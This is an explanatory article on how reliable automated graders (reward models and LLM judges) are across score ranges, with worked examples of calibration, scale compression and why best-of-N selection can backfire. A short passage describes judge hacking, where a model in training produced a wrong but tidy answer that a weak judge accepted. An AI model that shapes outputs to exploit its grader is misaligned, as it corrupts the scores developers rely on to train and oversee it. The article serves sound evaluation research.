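# Reliability of automated graders across score ranges and the handling of extreme scores

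## What does an automated score measure, and when can it be trusted?

An automated grader is a program, usually a language model, that scores the outputs of AI systems in place of a person. Developers and evaluators use these programs for much of their reviewing because AI systems produce far more text, code and logged behaviour than people can read. In *Skewed Score*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025) call them autograders and describe their reliability as mixed. A grader's scores may track the quality of the work in the middle of the scale but not near the ends. This matters because people most often act on extreme scores, such as when they keep or reward the best answer or investigate the most alarming one.

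### Two kinds of grader, three uses

A reward model is an automated grader that developers train on preference data. Annotators mark the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training adjusts the model until it tends to give the preferred answer the higher score. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the usual formula for the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B as σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the reward model's score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Scores of 3 and 1 give σ(2), or about 88%, and so do scores of 103 and 101. Because the formula uses only the difference, adding any constant to all the scores for one prompt changes none of the predictions, so a score of 3 on one prompt need not mean the same as a score of 3 on another. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly says that a reward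 model is not an absolute measuring device.

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) prompted to score outputs, often against a written rubric. It may be prompted to pick the better of two answers or to give a score, say from 0 to 100, using a description of what each range of scores means. These numerical scores look more like absolute measurements than a reward model's scores do, but one has to check whether they behave that way.

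People use the scores of both kinds of grader to measure a system, select outputs and train a model. To measure a system, an evaluator usually averages the scores of many outputs, perhaps a few thousand. In best-of-N selection, a system generates several answers to one prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. In training, the score serves as a reward, and each update makes high-scoring outputs more likely. A few wildly wrong scores have little effect on an average, but they can change the result of selection, which uses only the top score for each prompt. Training also pushes the model towards whatever scores highest, so *Chasing the Tail* (2025) treats accuracy among high-reward outputs as most important.

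### True quality and reference data

True quality is the property a score should track, such as correctness, helpfulness, or degree of danger. Researchers cannot observe it directly, so they measure it through expert ratings, answers that a program can check, or a stronger grader. Reference data are outputs that have both the grader's score and one of these trusted measures.

Statistics computed from a grader's verdicts alone can miss its errors, so they are not a safe substitute for reference data. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, tested several of them on short science answers built so that the correct verdict on every point was known in advance. One was KR-20, a standard index of how consistent a test's items are with one another. It was 0.5223 when computed from the grader's verdicts and 0.5231 when computed from error-free verdicts, even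 though 4.7% of the grader's verdicts were wrong. In simulations that held this error rate fixed, changing only how widely the answers varied in quality moved the index from 0.01 to 0.68, which shows that it mostly reflected the answers rather than the grader's accuracy.

Human preference labels are a less reliable reference than a failed unit test or a wrong sum, because they may depend on an answer's length or layout. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, found that simple models given only the surface form of answers could reproduce 55% to 67% of the labels in five public collections. An automated judge may therefore agree with such labels by favoring the same surface features as the annotators, while detecting little about quality.

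### The calibration curve and the trusted range

With reference data, one can plot the average true quality at each score. This is the calibration curve, G(s) = E[quality given score s], where E stands for the average.

In a hypothetical example, an automated grader and a panel of teachers mark the same essays from 0 to 100. We group the essays into narrow bands by the grader's score and average the teachers' marks in each band. Essays that the grader scores near 20 average 22 with the teachers, those near 50 average 49, and those near 70 average 68. Up to this point, the teachers' average rises with the grader's score, much as it should. It stays at about 70 for scores between 70 and 85, then falls, and essays with scores near 100 average only 55.

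The trusted range is the set of scores over which reference data show that the grader tracks true quality well enough for a stated use. On this curve, someone who wants to predict a teacher's mark from the score can trust it up to about 70. Someone who wants a batch of essays that average 60 or more can also trust scores on the flat stretch. Someone looking for the single best essay can't extend the range this way, because above 70 a higher score no longer indicates a better essay. An extreme score is one near the end of the scale or beyond most of the scores in the reference data. When a score is beyond most of the reference scores, there may be little reference data to check it against. If the teachers marked 200 essays, for example, the top half of one percent is a single essay.

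A second version of the curve replaces the score with its rank. Let u be the share of outputs that the grader scored lower, so that u = 0.99 marks the 99th percentile, and let Q(u) be the average true quality at that rank. Rescaling the scores doesn't change Q as long as their order stays the same, which makes Q suitable for reward models, whose units are arbitrary. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) estimates Q for 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top eighth of scores contained at least as large a share of correct answers as the whole pool. In the other six, all in code generation, the share was smaller. Falling curves are uncommon in these data but do occur, and an average over the whole scale would barely change if quality fell only in the top percentile.

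### Ranking, absolute scores and repeatability

A grader may rank outputs correctly, give them the right absolute scores, or give the same output the same score when grading it again. It can have any one of these properties without the others.

Repeatability is the easiest property to demonstrate and the weakest evidence of quality. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small judges score 300 answers three times each, and had nine people mark the same answers. One judge gave an identical score on all three runs for 97.3% of the answers, but its scores correlated with the people's average at only 0.275 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relation, 0 none) and were 23 points too high on average. The nine people agreed closely with one another, so the mismatch was mainly due to the judge. Both judges were weak by current standards, so the low correlation may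 not apply to stronger ones, but stronger judges can also be consistent without being accurate. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, including leading models of April 2026, and showed them pairs of answers in both orders. An unbiased judge should favour each position half the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a widely used commercial model from Google, missed that even split by 12.5 percentage points while scoring 0.988 out of 1 for agreement with itself. Repeatability can't be assumed either. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), one judge reached the same verdict on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases.

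A grader can also rank items correctly while giving them inaccurate scores. *BMMS* (2026), a study of how well language models comply with written policies, swapped its judge for two others. A single model's compliance score varied by as much as 0.216 across the three judges, against the study's own tolerance of 0.05. Yet the two replacement judges ranked the models identically, and their ranking differed from the original judge's only by one swapped pair that had been 0.02 apart. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), a judge broadly shared a human rater's ranking of several treatments of computer code (rank correlation 0.77) but reported a gap between the treatments 2.8 times as large. With one rater and 20 pairs, that study cannot establish whether the judge, the rater or both were wrong about the gap. Conversely, a grader that gave every essay the class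 average would show no overall bias but could not rank the essays.

Correlation is the usual summary of how well a grader ranks, and it can hide an error exactly where selection and training look. Consider five invented outputs, with true quality and score both on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Output | True quality | Grader's score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| C | 45 | 50 | +5 |
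| D | 75 | 75 | 0 |
| E | 50 | 85 | +35 |

The two columns have a correlation of 0.90, as do their ranks, and the grader orders nine of the ten possible pairs correctly. But anyone who keeps only the top-scored output will choose E, whose true score is 50, over D, whose true score is 75. The grader's average score is 47 against a true average of 39, and nearly all of the excess is due to E. A model trained on these scores would learn to produce more work like E. The high correlation comes largely from A and B, which are so bad that they are easy to grade as bad. Among C, D and E alone, the correlation drops to 0.39.

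Real judges show similar patterns. Zhu's judge had a correlation of 0.92 with the correct totals, but it gave credit for 10.4% of the points that answers lacked and missed only 0.1% of the points they contained, so almost all its errors raised scores. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found a correlation of 0.47 across 5,000 prompts but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Some prompts get good answers from every system and others get poor ones, and a judge that detects this difference gets a respectable overall correlation even if it is little help in choosing between two answers to the same prompt.

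### What an extreme score can mean

An extreme score, such as Output E's 85, may come from an exceptional output, a grader error, or an output that exploits the grader.

An extreme score may come from an exceptional output, in which case it is right or nearly right, or from a grader error. A grader error is a misjudgement that would have happened whoever or whatever produced the output, such as a misread table or an invented merit. Such errors gather at the top of the scale because, if a score is the sum of true quality and an error, and quality has an upper limit, a score far above that limit must contain a large error. If very large errors are common enough (if their distribution has a heavy tail), they can occur on poor outputs nearly as easily as on good ones. Gui and colleagues prove that average quality at ever higher scores then returns to the average of all outputs, so a sufficiently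 extreme score gives no information about quality.

Exploitation differs from ordinary error in that training, selection or a person's design has shaped the output to suit the grader's weaknesses. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) describes a small model in training against a weak judge. The model had to work out a city's population from two others, and the correct answer was 12,000. It wrote that 3 × 2000 − 500 is 550, skipped a doubling, and arrived at 1,550. The answer was in the short, tidy format that the task called for, and the judge accepted it. A single case like this cannot show whether training had found a weakness or the judge had made an ordinary error, so the two are hard to tell apart in practice. The distinction still matters because ordinary errors should keep roughly the rate they had in the reference data as long as the outputs come from the same source, whereas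 exploitation can grow as training continues.

Evaluations of harm are meant to find the rare output that is exceptionally dangerous. Suppose a grader scores how much usable help a response would give someone planning an attack, and one response in ten thousand scores far above the rest. That response may be the only dangerous one in the set, or it may be harmless text full of alarming words. It may also come from an automated search that kept whatever the grader scored highest.

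The score is the same in each case, so it cannot distinguish between the cases, and the overall pattern of scores is little better. When Gui and colleagues tried to predict where limiting the number of candidates would improve selection, a measure of the spread of the top scores did worse than guessing (0.355, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), while a measure that also used the correct answers reached 0.983. Telling the cases apart requires someone to examine the outputs, or reference data from similar outputs.

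### How far a trusted range carries over

A trusted score range applies only to one grader, one task, one source of outputs and one use. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) partly accounts for this by training a separate predictor of good scores for each combination of judge, task and quality assessed. It counts a judge's score as good if it lies within a fixed tolerance of an expert's.

A grader's reliability depends on its instructions as well as its model. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reworded safety policies without changing their meaning and counted how often verdicts changed. The most consistent judge under one policy was the least consistent under another. A grader can also change while its instructions stay the same. Norman and colleagues point out that companies update the models they host, sometimes without notice.

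Tasks matter at least as much. The same 21 judges moved up or down the rankings by as many as 14 places from one benchmark to another. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026), a study by researchers at the software vendor Sprinklr, compared human and LLM scores for customer-service calls. On two safety measures, the human scores were three to six times the LLM scores in telecom calls but only 1.1 to 1.8 times in retail calls, with the same judges and definitions.

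A grader's reliability may depend on whether a person or a language model wrote the work being graded. *BenGER* (2026) tested whether an LLM judge could replace a human reviewer in German law, taking one expert's marks as the reference. On solutions written by people, the judge won the comparison with 60% of the reviewers, which was enough to pass. On solutions written by language models, it won against none of them. There were only five reviewers, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the result suggests that validating a grader on human work may not show that it is reliable on model output.

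The last factor is how the score is used, which is the easiest to overlook because the grader stays the same when the use changes. When picking the best of four answers, Landesberg's judge captured only 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have brought. Landesberg accepts that overall agreement can still be an appropriate check for someone who only wants to compare whole systems across many prompts.

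## Do graders make different errors on weak, average and strong work?

If a grader scores every essay 50 points too low, adding 50 points to each score corrects the error. Errors that depend on the quality of the work are harder to correct. If a grader scores weak essays too high and strong essays too low, a pattern called scale compression, adding a constant reduces the error at one end of the scale and increases it at the other. Researchers in educational testing have long studied human examiners for both scale compression and severity, which is a rater's average shift up or down.

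### Twelve judges on the same essays

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) audited 12 LLM judges from four providers on 2,377 student essays. Of these, 977 were Portuguese practice essays for the ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, which are scored from 0 to 1,000. The other 1,400 were English essays from a 2012 grading competition, in four sets with different tasks and scales. Each judge scored each essay three times using a written rubric, except that one judge became unavailable before the English round. Sunkavalli fixed the main hypotheses and decision rules before collecting the data.

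On the Portuguese essays, all twelve judges had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average scores differed by as much as 219 points. Llama 3.3 70B, the most lenient, averaged 30 points above the human scores, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the harshest, averaged 189 points below them. Correlation doesn't measure this difference, because adding a constant to all of a grader's scores leaves the correlation unchanged. Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick both had a correlation of 0.53, yet Sonnet's scores were 149 points lower on average.

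Two trained raters marked each English essay, so the judges can be compared with people. The two raters' averages differed by only 0.7% to 1.0% of the score range, depending on the set, while the judges' averages spanned 15% to 33% of it. Eleven judges would tend to show a wider gap than two people anyway, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations, and the judges' were 8 to 15 times as large. Training may explain part of the difference, since the judges had only a prompt to work from.

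Severity matters when a score must reach a pass mark. Sunkavalli set a pass mark of 4 out of 6 on one English set and counted the essays that one human rater passed and a judge failed. These made up 11% to 86% of the whole set, depending on the judge, with a median of 66%. When the other human rater replaced the judge, the figure was 4%.

A judge's severity also depends on the rubric. The judges kept nearly the same order from lenient to harsh when Sunkavalli reworded the Portuguese rubric (a rank correlation of 0.89), but the order changed considerably with a reworded English rubric (0.56).

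Sunkavalli then divided the Portuguese essays into fifths by their human scores. The twelve judges scored the weakest fifth an average of 62 points above the human scores and the strongest fifth 216 points below them. Across all essays, the judges' scores were about 88 points too low on average. Adding 88 points to every score would remove this average error but leave the weakest fifth 150 points too high and the strongest 128 points too low.

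### Regression to the mean

A grader could produce this pattern, which looks like strong compression, without compressing scores at all, because human scores also contain errors. An essay may reach the top fifth because it is very good, or because it is fairly good and the human marker was generous that day. The top fifth therefore contains a disproportionate number of essays marked too generously, and the bottom fifth a disproportionate number marked too harshly. A second, independent marker would not repeat those errors, so the second set of marks would be less extreme on average, an effect called regression to the mean.

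The size of the effect depends on the reliability of the human scores, ρ, which is the share of their variance that comes from true quality. In the simplest case, essays with a human score of h have an average true quality of

μ + ρ(h − μ),

where μ is the average score. A perfect grader, one that always reported true quality, would therefore appear to make an error of −(1 − ρ)(h − μ), which is negative for high-scoring essays and positive for low-scoring ones.

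Suppose human scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 200, and ρ is 0.64. The essays with the top fifth of human scores average about 780, but their true quality averages 500 + 0.64 × 280, about 679. A perfect grader would therefore seem 101 points too harsh on the top fifth and 101 points too generous on the bottom fifth.

The Portuguese essays have only one published human score each, so nobody can measure ρ for them directly. Their human scores have a standard deviation of about 180 points, which puts the averages of the top and bottom fifths roughly 500 points apart. The judges' error changes by 278 points between those two groups. Regression to the mean could explain all of that change only if ρ were about 0.45. On the English essays, the correlation between the two trained raters, which estimates ρ for those essays, was 0.62 to 0.77. Unless the Portuguese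 scores are much noisier, some of the compression is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Sunkavalli treats the figures of 62 and 216 as upper bounds.

### Sorting by one rater and measuring against another

Having two human raters makes it possible to remove the effect of regression to the mean. Sunkavalli sorted each English set into bands by the scores of one rater (Rater A), then compared the judges' scores in each band with those of the other (Rater B). Rater A's errors still influence which band an essay falls into, but Rater B's do not. If a judge's scores fall further below Rater B's in higher bands, regression to the mean is therefore not the reason.

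As a control, Sunkavalli ran the same calculation on Rater A's scores. Regression to the mean should make Rater A look too generous in the top bands and too harsh in the bottom ones, which is the opposite of compression.

The results differed from set to set. On sets 1 and 7, the error of all 11 judges moved downward as quality rose, with median slopes of −0.72 on a 5-point range and −3.28 on a 12-point range. The control slopes on both sets were positive, as expected. Set 2 showed no compression. On set 8, a set of long narratives, the pattern reversed, and the judges were harsher on weak essays than on strong ones, with a median slope of +2.04 on a 25-point range.

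The same judges thus compressed the scale on some tasks and not on others. Nobody has established why, and the analysis by quality level was exploratory, unlike the main test of severity. The results still show that compression is not a fixed trait of a judge. Correcting it requires an adjustment that varies with the score. In Sunkavalli's tests, recalibration removed most of the average shift but left much of each judge's disagreement over individual essays.

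Compression does not necessarily change the order of the scores. If a grader maps true scores of 20, 50 and 90 to 35, 50 and 70, it still ranks the three outputs correctly. But compression makes it easier for random error to change the ranking. Two strong essays that should be 20 points apart may be scored 8 points apart, and an error of 10 points can then reverse them.

### Errors by level on other quality scales

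Compression is hard to separate from noise in a second set of essays. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared automated judges with human labels in nine collections. On essays by language learners, three low-cost LLM judges matched the human label on only 14% to 30% of ratings, while a human rater matched the average of the other raters 51% of the time. The LLM judges rarely used the top two of the five levels, and they scored essays further below the human label as that label rose.

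Some of that growth is regression to the mean. When one human rater's score rose by a full level, another's rose by only half a level on average. The labels also exaggerate the judges' harshness, because the study rounded half levels up, which affected 47% of the labels on these essays. But the labels don't make low scores unavoidable. Perplexity's Decider, a different kind of automated judge that returns probabilities for a fixed list of answers and writes no explanation, reached 51% on the same labels.

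In other studies the error is concentrated at the weak end. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) examined judges that grade how relevant a passage is to a search query. The judges rarely gave an irrelevant passage the highest grade, but they often called it marginally or moderately relevant, and they seldom graded any passage lower than people did. The two small judges in Tiwari's experiment also scored too high on average. Regression to the mean cannot explain that, because it cancels out over a complete set of outputs. But all the answers came from GPT-2, a very weak model, so there were no strong answers to show whether the judges compress the scale or are lenient throughout.

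Automated graders may also make the opposite error and score weak work too low. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code*, the judge scored the raw output of a decompiler, a program that reconstructs source code, lower than the human rater did. The two scored the improved version similarly, so the raw output accounted for almost all of the inflated gap between the two versions in the judge's scores.

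LLM judges also differ in how they use the scale. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026), a study of clinical scoring, cites earlier work in which LLM judges avoided extreme ratings. *Autorubric* (2026), a framework for rubric-based grading, reports judges whose scores cluster at the ends of the scale. A developer therefore can't assume the direction of the error without checking it on the task.

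### Errors on harm scales

On a harm scale, high scores mark dangerous outputs, so a grader that scores the top of the scale too low understates the worst cases. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) tested three leading models on a severity scale for the actions of AI agents that use software tools. All three did very well by the usual measures. Each matched the reference level in more than 85% of cases, with an average error under 0.4 of a level. Each also had a weighted kappa above 0.8, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and penalizes large misses more heavily.

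All three judges scored every level 6 case as level 4. In these cases, an agent sent something to an outside party and a later step made the harm worse. The judges' scores reflected the worst single action but not the escalation, so a rubric that explicitly asked about escalation might reduce the error. The judges agreed so well with the reference overall that missing every level 6 case barely affected the summary figures. Claude Opus 4.8 also tended to score harmless level 0 cases as level 2.

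*FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, uses two scales from 0 to 100. The defense scale measures how well a model resists repeated attempts to obtain dangerous help, and the harm scale measures how usable its dangerous answers are. Three experts scored 50 items on each scale. The LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, averaged 23.8 points higher than the experts on defense, which makes a model look safer than it is, and 18.4 points higher on harm, which makes it look more dangerous.

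On both the defense and harm scales, the judge overrated most where the correct score was low. Its error was largest on the most unsafe dialogues, which have low defense scores, and smallest on the most harmful answers, which have high harm scores. Compression could cause this, and so could the upper limit of the scale, because a judge can't overrate an answer by 20 points if it deserves 95. This is worse on the defense scale, because there the judge is least accurate about the models' most serious failures.

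Some validation studies cannot detect such errors. *MHSafeEval* (2026) rates harm in AI counselors' replies on a scale from 1 to 5. To check its judge against human annotators, the study counted every score of 2 or more as harmful. The judge agreed with the annotators on 78% to 87% of the dialogues and caught at least 91.5% of those they considered harmful. But a judge that gave every severe case a 2 would have obtained the same results.

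### The distance between adjacent scores

All these comparisons subtract one score from another, which assumes that every point on the scale is the same size. This may be false for a rubric that runs from 1 to 10, where going from 6 to 7 may take a much larger improvement than going from 9 to 10. According to *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026), treating such scores as evenly spaced, as leaderboards routinely do, can reverse the apparent direction of an effect, and collecting more data does not correct this.

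An ordered logistic model estimates the spacing from the scores themselves. It assumes that each output has a position φ on a continuous latent scale, a scale that nobody observes directly. Boundaries called cutpoints divide this latent scale into bands, one for each score. The model links the two with the equation

logit P(score ≤ j) = c_j − φ,

where c_j is the cutpoint above score j, and logit p is the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p). As φ rises, low scores become less likely. Fitting the model to a set of scores yields the positions of the outputs and the cutpoints together.

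Dubois and colleagues illustrate this with simulated scores from 1 to 10. The estimated cutpoints c_6 and c_7 are 1.29 and 3.11, so the step from 6 to 7 covers 1.82 units. The step from 9 to 10 runs from 5.60 to 6.22 and covers only 0.62. The units are log-odds, so improving an output by 1.82 units multiplies its odds of exceeding any given score by about 6, while improving it by 0.62 units multiplies them by only 1.9. A one-point error in the middle of this scale is therefore about three times as large, in these units, as one at the top.

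A wide step may mean that the rubric places an important threshold there, that it is missing a level, or that graders are reluctant to give higher scores. A narrow step may mean that two levels describe almost the same quality. The cutpoints alone don't show which explanation is correct.

The estimates are also least certain at the ends of the scale, where there are usually few scores. Dubois and colleagues start by assuming that a typical step is about 0.9 units, then update the estimates from the data. In their example, the estimates for the two lowest steps were 0.82 and 0.86, close to the starting value. When there is little data, such estimates may mostly reflect the starting assumption.

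The simplest version of the model also cannot detect compression, where a grader is lenient on weak work and harsh on strong work, because it gives each grader a single severity term that moves all of that grader's scores in the same direction. To detect compression, researchers must either let the grader's cutpoints differ from those of the human raters or compare errors across score bands, as Sunkavalli did.

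### The spread of quality behind the scores

Item response theory, a family of models from educational testing, separates a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Applied to graders, it separates the quality of an output from the way a grader uses the scale. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, applied it to seven judges on text and image tasks. Their model gives the probability that an output scores at least k as

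P(Y ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β_k))).

Here θ is the quality of the output, and β_k is the quality above which the judge is more likely than not to give a score of k or more. The term α describes how sharply the judge separates outputs on either side of β_k. This is the ordered logistic model with α added.

A judge normally gives an output one score, whereas an exam has many questions. To obtain repeated measurements, Choi and colleagues ran each judge with four versions of its prompt: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms. They then calculated the difference in median θ between the outputs that received the judge's highest score and those that received its lowest. The ratio of this difference to the same difference for human annotators compares the spread of quality across the judge's scores with the spread across people's scores.

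Of the 140 ratios, one for each of seven judges on each of 20 criteria, 136 were above 1. Most ratios for text were between 1 and 2.5, and those for image quality reached 4.40. Larger models were no closer to people than smaller ones. Choi and colleagues conclude that judges rate differences in quality as wider than people do.

This finding is compatible with the evidence of compression. The latent scale has no natural units, so the model fixes its standard deviation at about 1, separately for each judge and for the human annotators. The ratio therefore depends on how unusual an output must be to receive an end score. Suppose a judge's scores crowd into the middle of the scale, with only 2% of outputs getting the top score and 2% the bottom, while people give each of these scores to 20%. The medians of the judge's two end groups would lie about 4.7 units apart and those of the human groups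 about 2.6, a ratio of 1.8. Human disagreement may raise the ratio further, because noisy ratings pull the estimates of θ towards the average and narrow the human spread.

Choi and colleagues plotted the judges' estimates of quality against the human scores. For the coherence of news summaries, all seven judges' estimates rose steadily with the human score, but at different rates, an error that rescaling may correct. For the visual quality of edited images, some judges' estimates stayed flat or fell as the human score rose, which suggests that the judges and the people were assessing different things, a problem that rescaling can't fix. The image results deserve less weight, however, because no judge met the study's standard for stability when the prompt changed slightly.

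Work of equal quality can pose very different problems for a judge, depending on what the judge has to assess. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fitted a related model to ratings of 1,600 news summaries by 17 small judges and eight people. They then measured how far the ratings deviated from the model's predictions, which allowed for each summary's quality and each rater's severity. The judges' estimates of quality correlated with people's at 0.37, but the sizes of the deviations correlated at only 0.09 (by rank). Judges had the most trouble with factual consistency, where 75% of their ratings counted as hard, against 51% for people. For coherence, the figures were 35% for judges and 57% for people.

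### Floors and ceilings

A ceiling effect occurs when many outputs share the highest score, and a floor effect when many share the lowest. In either case the grader cannot rank the outputs that share a score, even if they differ greatly in quality.

*Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) had several judges score solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10. Two Qwen judges gave scores clustered near 10, while two GPT-OSS judges used most of the scale. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) measured how such clustering affects comparisons. It used pairs of answers in which GPT-4 had preferred one, and other models scored each answer separately from 1 to 5. Llama 70B gave the preferred answer a higher score in 50.1% of pairs, and InternLM2.5 20B did so in only 16.9%. Many of the remaining pairs were tied, since most answers seem good when a judge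 sees them one at a time.

Scores can cluster at the ceiling even when the grader isn't lenient. In *Explain Your Code* (Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion, 2026), automated tests gave most submissions in a university programming course of 247 students scores at the ceiling. An AI examiner also questioned the students about their programs, and those scores varied and correlated at 0.42 with the students' grade averages. The tests may have been accurate, since they checked whether a program worked and most programs did, but they couldn't show which students understood their code.

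The rubric can also be at fault. In *Enabling Multi-Agent Systems as Learning Designers* (2025), an LLM judge gave several lesson-design systems nearly full marks on criteria such as inclusivity. Teachers' numerical ratings on the same rubrics were also inconclusive, but their written comments distinguished between the systems.

Scores near the top of a scale can look more precise than they are. On the defense scale in *FUSE*, Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.8 both averaged 99.6 out of 100, with margins of error of about 0.3 points, while models in the middle of the scale had margins of up to 2.6 points. The two leading models' margins were narrow because their scores had almost no room to vary, and the test could not rank them. Some of those high scores may not reflect the models' own behavior, because the judge gives nearly full marks when a model's service returns an empty reply.

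The same framework has a floor effect. Its multiple-choice questions have four options, so guessing is right 25% of the time. If the tested models score no higher than that on a question, the results cannot show whether it is slightly too hard for them or far beyond them. *FUSE* assigns all such questions the same maximum difficulty.

Adding levels to the scale makes scores more reliable, up to a point. When Choi and colleagues replaced a 3-point scale for dialogue with a 5-point one, the estimated share of variation due to real differences in quality rose from 0.57–0.87 to 0.90–0.95. A 7-point scale brought no consistent further gain. *Autorubric* recommends coarser scales because judges match human labels more often when there are fewer levels, but fewer levels also produce more ties. When several answers tie for the top score, picking the highest-scored one means picking among them at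 random.

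## Why can choosing the highest-scored output give a worse result?

Best-of-N selection keeps the highest-scored of N outputs. With a perfect grader, raising N from 4 to 64 would give an output at least as good on average. But an imperfect grader may give the top score to the output it overrates most instead of the best one. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

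The winner's curse makes the winning score too high on average, but the winning output can still be much better than a random one. Selection does harm only if the outputs with the very highest scores are worse than those with somewhat lower scores, and if N is large enough for the sample to include them.

### What a larger N selects

Here Q(u) is again the average true quality at rank u, the share of outputs that score lower. Suppose a system generates N outputs independently, with no tied scores. Each output's rank is then equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The highest of the N ranks is below u only if all N are below u, which has probability u^N. Differentiating this gives the probability density of the winner's rank, N u^(N−1). Averaging Q over that density gives the expected true quality of the selected output:

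V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) N u^(N−1) du.

Khalaf and colleagues developed this kind of rank-based analysis, and Gui and colleagues turned it into a test for reward models. When N is 1, the density is flat and V(1) is the average quality of all outputs. As N grows, the density concentrates near u = 1. The chance that the selected output comes from the top 1% of scores is 1 − 0.99^N, which is 10% for N = 10, 47% for N = 64 and 92% for N = 256. At N = 64, nearly half of all selections therefore come from a part of the curve that has only 1% of the weight in an ordinary average.

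The formula uses only ranks, so correcting a grader for severity or scale compression has no effect on best-of-N selection unless the correction also reorders the outputs.

A second formula gives the value of one more output:

V(N+1) − V(N) = ∫₀¹ u^N (1 − u) dQ(u).

The new output changes the result only if it outscores all N earlier ones. The winner's rank then rises, and the gain or loss is the difference in Q between the old and new ranks. The weight u^N (1 − u) is the probability that the old winner lies below u and the new output above it. This weight is largest at u = N/(N+1), so the effect of going from 9 outputs to 10 depends mainly on how Q changes near the 90th percentile, and the effect of going from 99 to 100 depends mainly on how it changes near the 99th. An extra output can lower the expected quality only if Q falls somewhere as rank rises.

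Gui and colleagues also prove that V(N) cannot change direction more often than Q does. So if Q has a single peak, V(N) has at most one, and once an extra output stops helping, later ones won't help either. V(N) can turn more than once if Q does, so Khalaf and colleagues' statement that it turns at most once for any bounded measure of quality is too general. For example, if quality is 0 below rank 0.5, 1 from there to 0.99, 0 from 0.99 to 0.9999, and 1 above that, V(N) rises to 0.93 at N = 6, falls to about 0.05 near N = 460, and climbs back towards 1.

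### A grader that fails on one output in a hundred

Suppose a grader ranks outputs perfectly except at the very top, where its highest-scored 1% are worthless. Let Q(u) = u up to 0.99 and 0 above it. The integral then stops at 0.99, and

V(N) = ∫₀^0.99 N u^N du = N/(N+1) × 0.99^(N+1).

As N grows, the factor N/(N+1), which is what a perfect ranking would achieve, rises towards 1, while the factor 0.99^(N+1) falls towards 0 because the candidates are more likely to include a worthless output.

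| N | Chance that the winner is in the top 1% | V(N) | V(N) without the defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| 64 | 47% | 0.51 | 0.98 |
| 256 | 92% | 0.08 | 1.00 |

The value of the selected output rises with N at first, peaks at N = 9 and N = 10, which tie exactly, and then falls. From N = 69 onwards, the selected output is worse on average than one picked at random. Yet this grader puts 98% of random pairs of outputs in the right order, so it would look excellent on a test of pairwise accuracy.

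The example is more extreme than most real cases because quality drops straight to zero and every prompt has the same defect. But a milder drop has the same effect on a smaller scale.

### How the distribution of errors decides the outcome

Whether Q decreases at the highest scores depends largely on how often the grader makes very large errors. In the simplest model, the score is true quality plus a random error. Quality has an upper limit, and the error has the same distribution for good and bad outputs.

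Suppose half of all outputs are correct, with quality 1, and half are incorrect, with quality 0. A score of 5 then means the grader's error was 4 if the output is correct and 5 if it is incorrect. The rarer an error of 5 is relative to an error of 4, the more likely the output is to be correct. The table gives the probability that an output is correct at several scores, for three error distributions.

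| Score | Gaussian error (standard deviation 1) | Laplace error (scale 1) | Student's t error (3 degrees of freedom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| 20 | above 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| 100 | above 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.51 |

A Gaussian distribution is a bell curve, whose tails thin out very quickly. An error of 4 is 90 times as likely as an error of 5, and this ratio keeps growing for larger errors. Extreme scores are therefore increasingly reliable, and V(N) approaches the best possible quality, but slowly, because the highest of N Gaussian errors grows only with the square root of log N.

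With Laplace errors, an error of any size is 2.7 times as likely as one a full point larger, so every score above 1 is equally good evidence. V(N) rises to a plateau and stays there, so generating more outputs uses more computation but doesn't make the result worse.

Student's t is a bell-shaped distribution with heavy tails, which get heavier with fewer degrees of freedom. Errors of 99 and 100 are almost equally common, so a score of 100 is almost no evidence of whether the output is correct. The probability that it is correct returns toward 0.5, the average for all outputs. So if selection helps at some moderate N, there is a best N, and a larger N loses part of the gain. Gui and colleagues calculated the best N for this right-or-wrong case as 5 with one degree of freedom, 11 with three, and 22 to 24 with five. Tripling the size of the errors barely changed these numbers.

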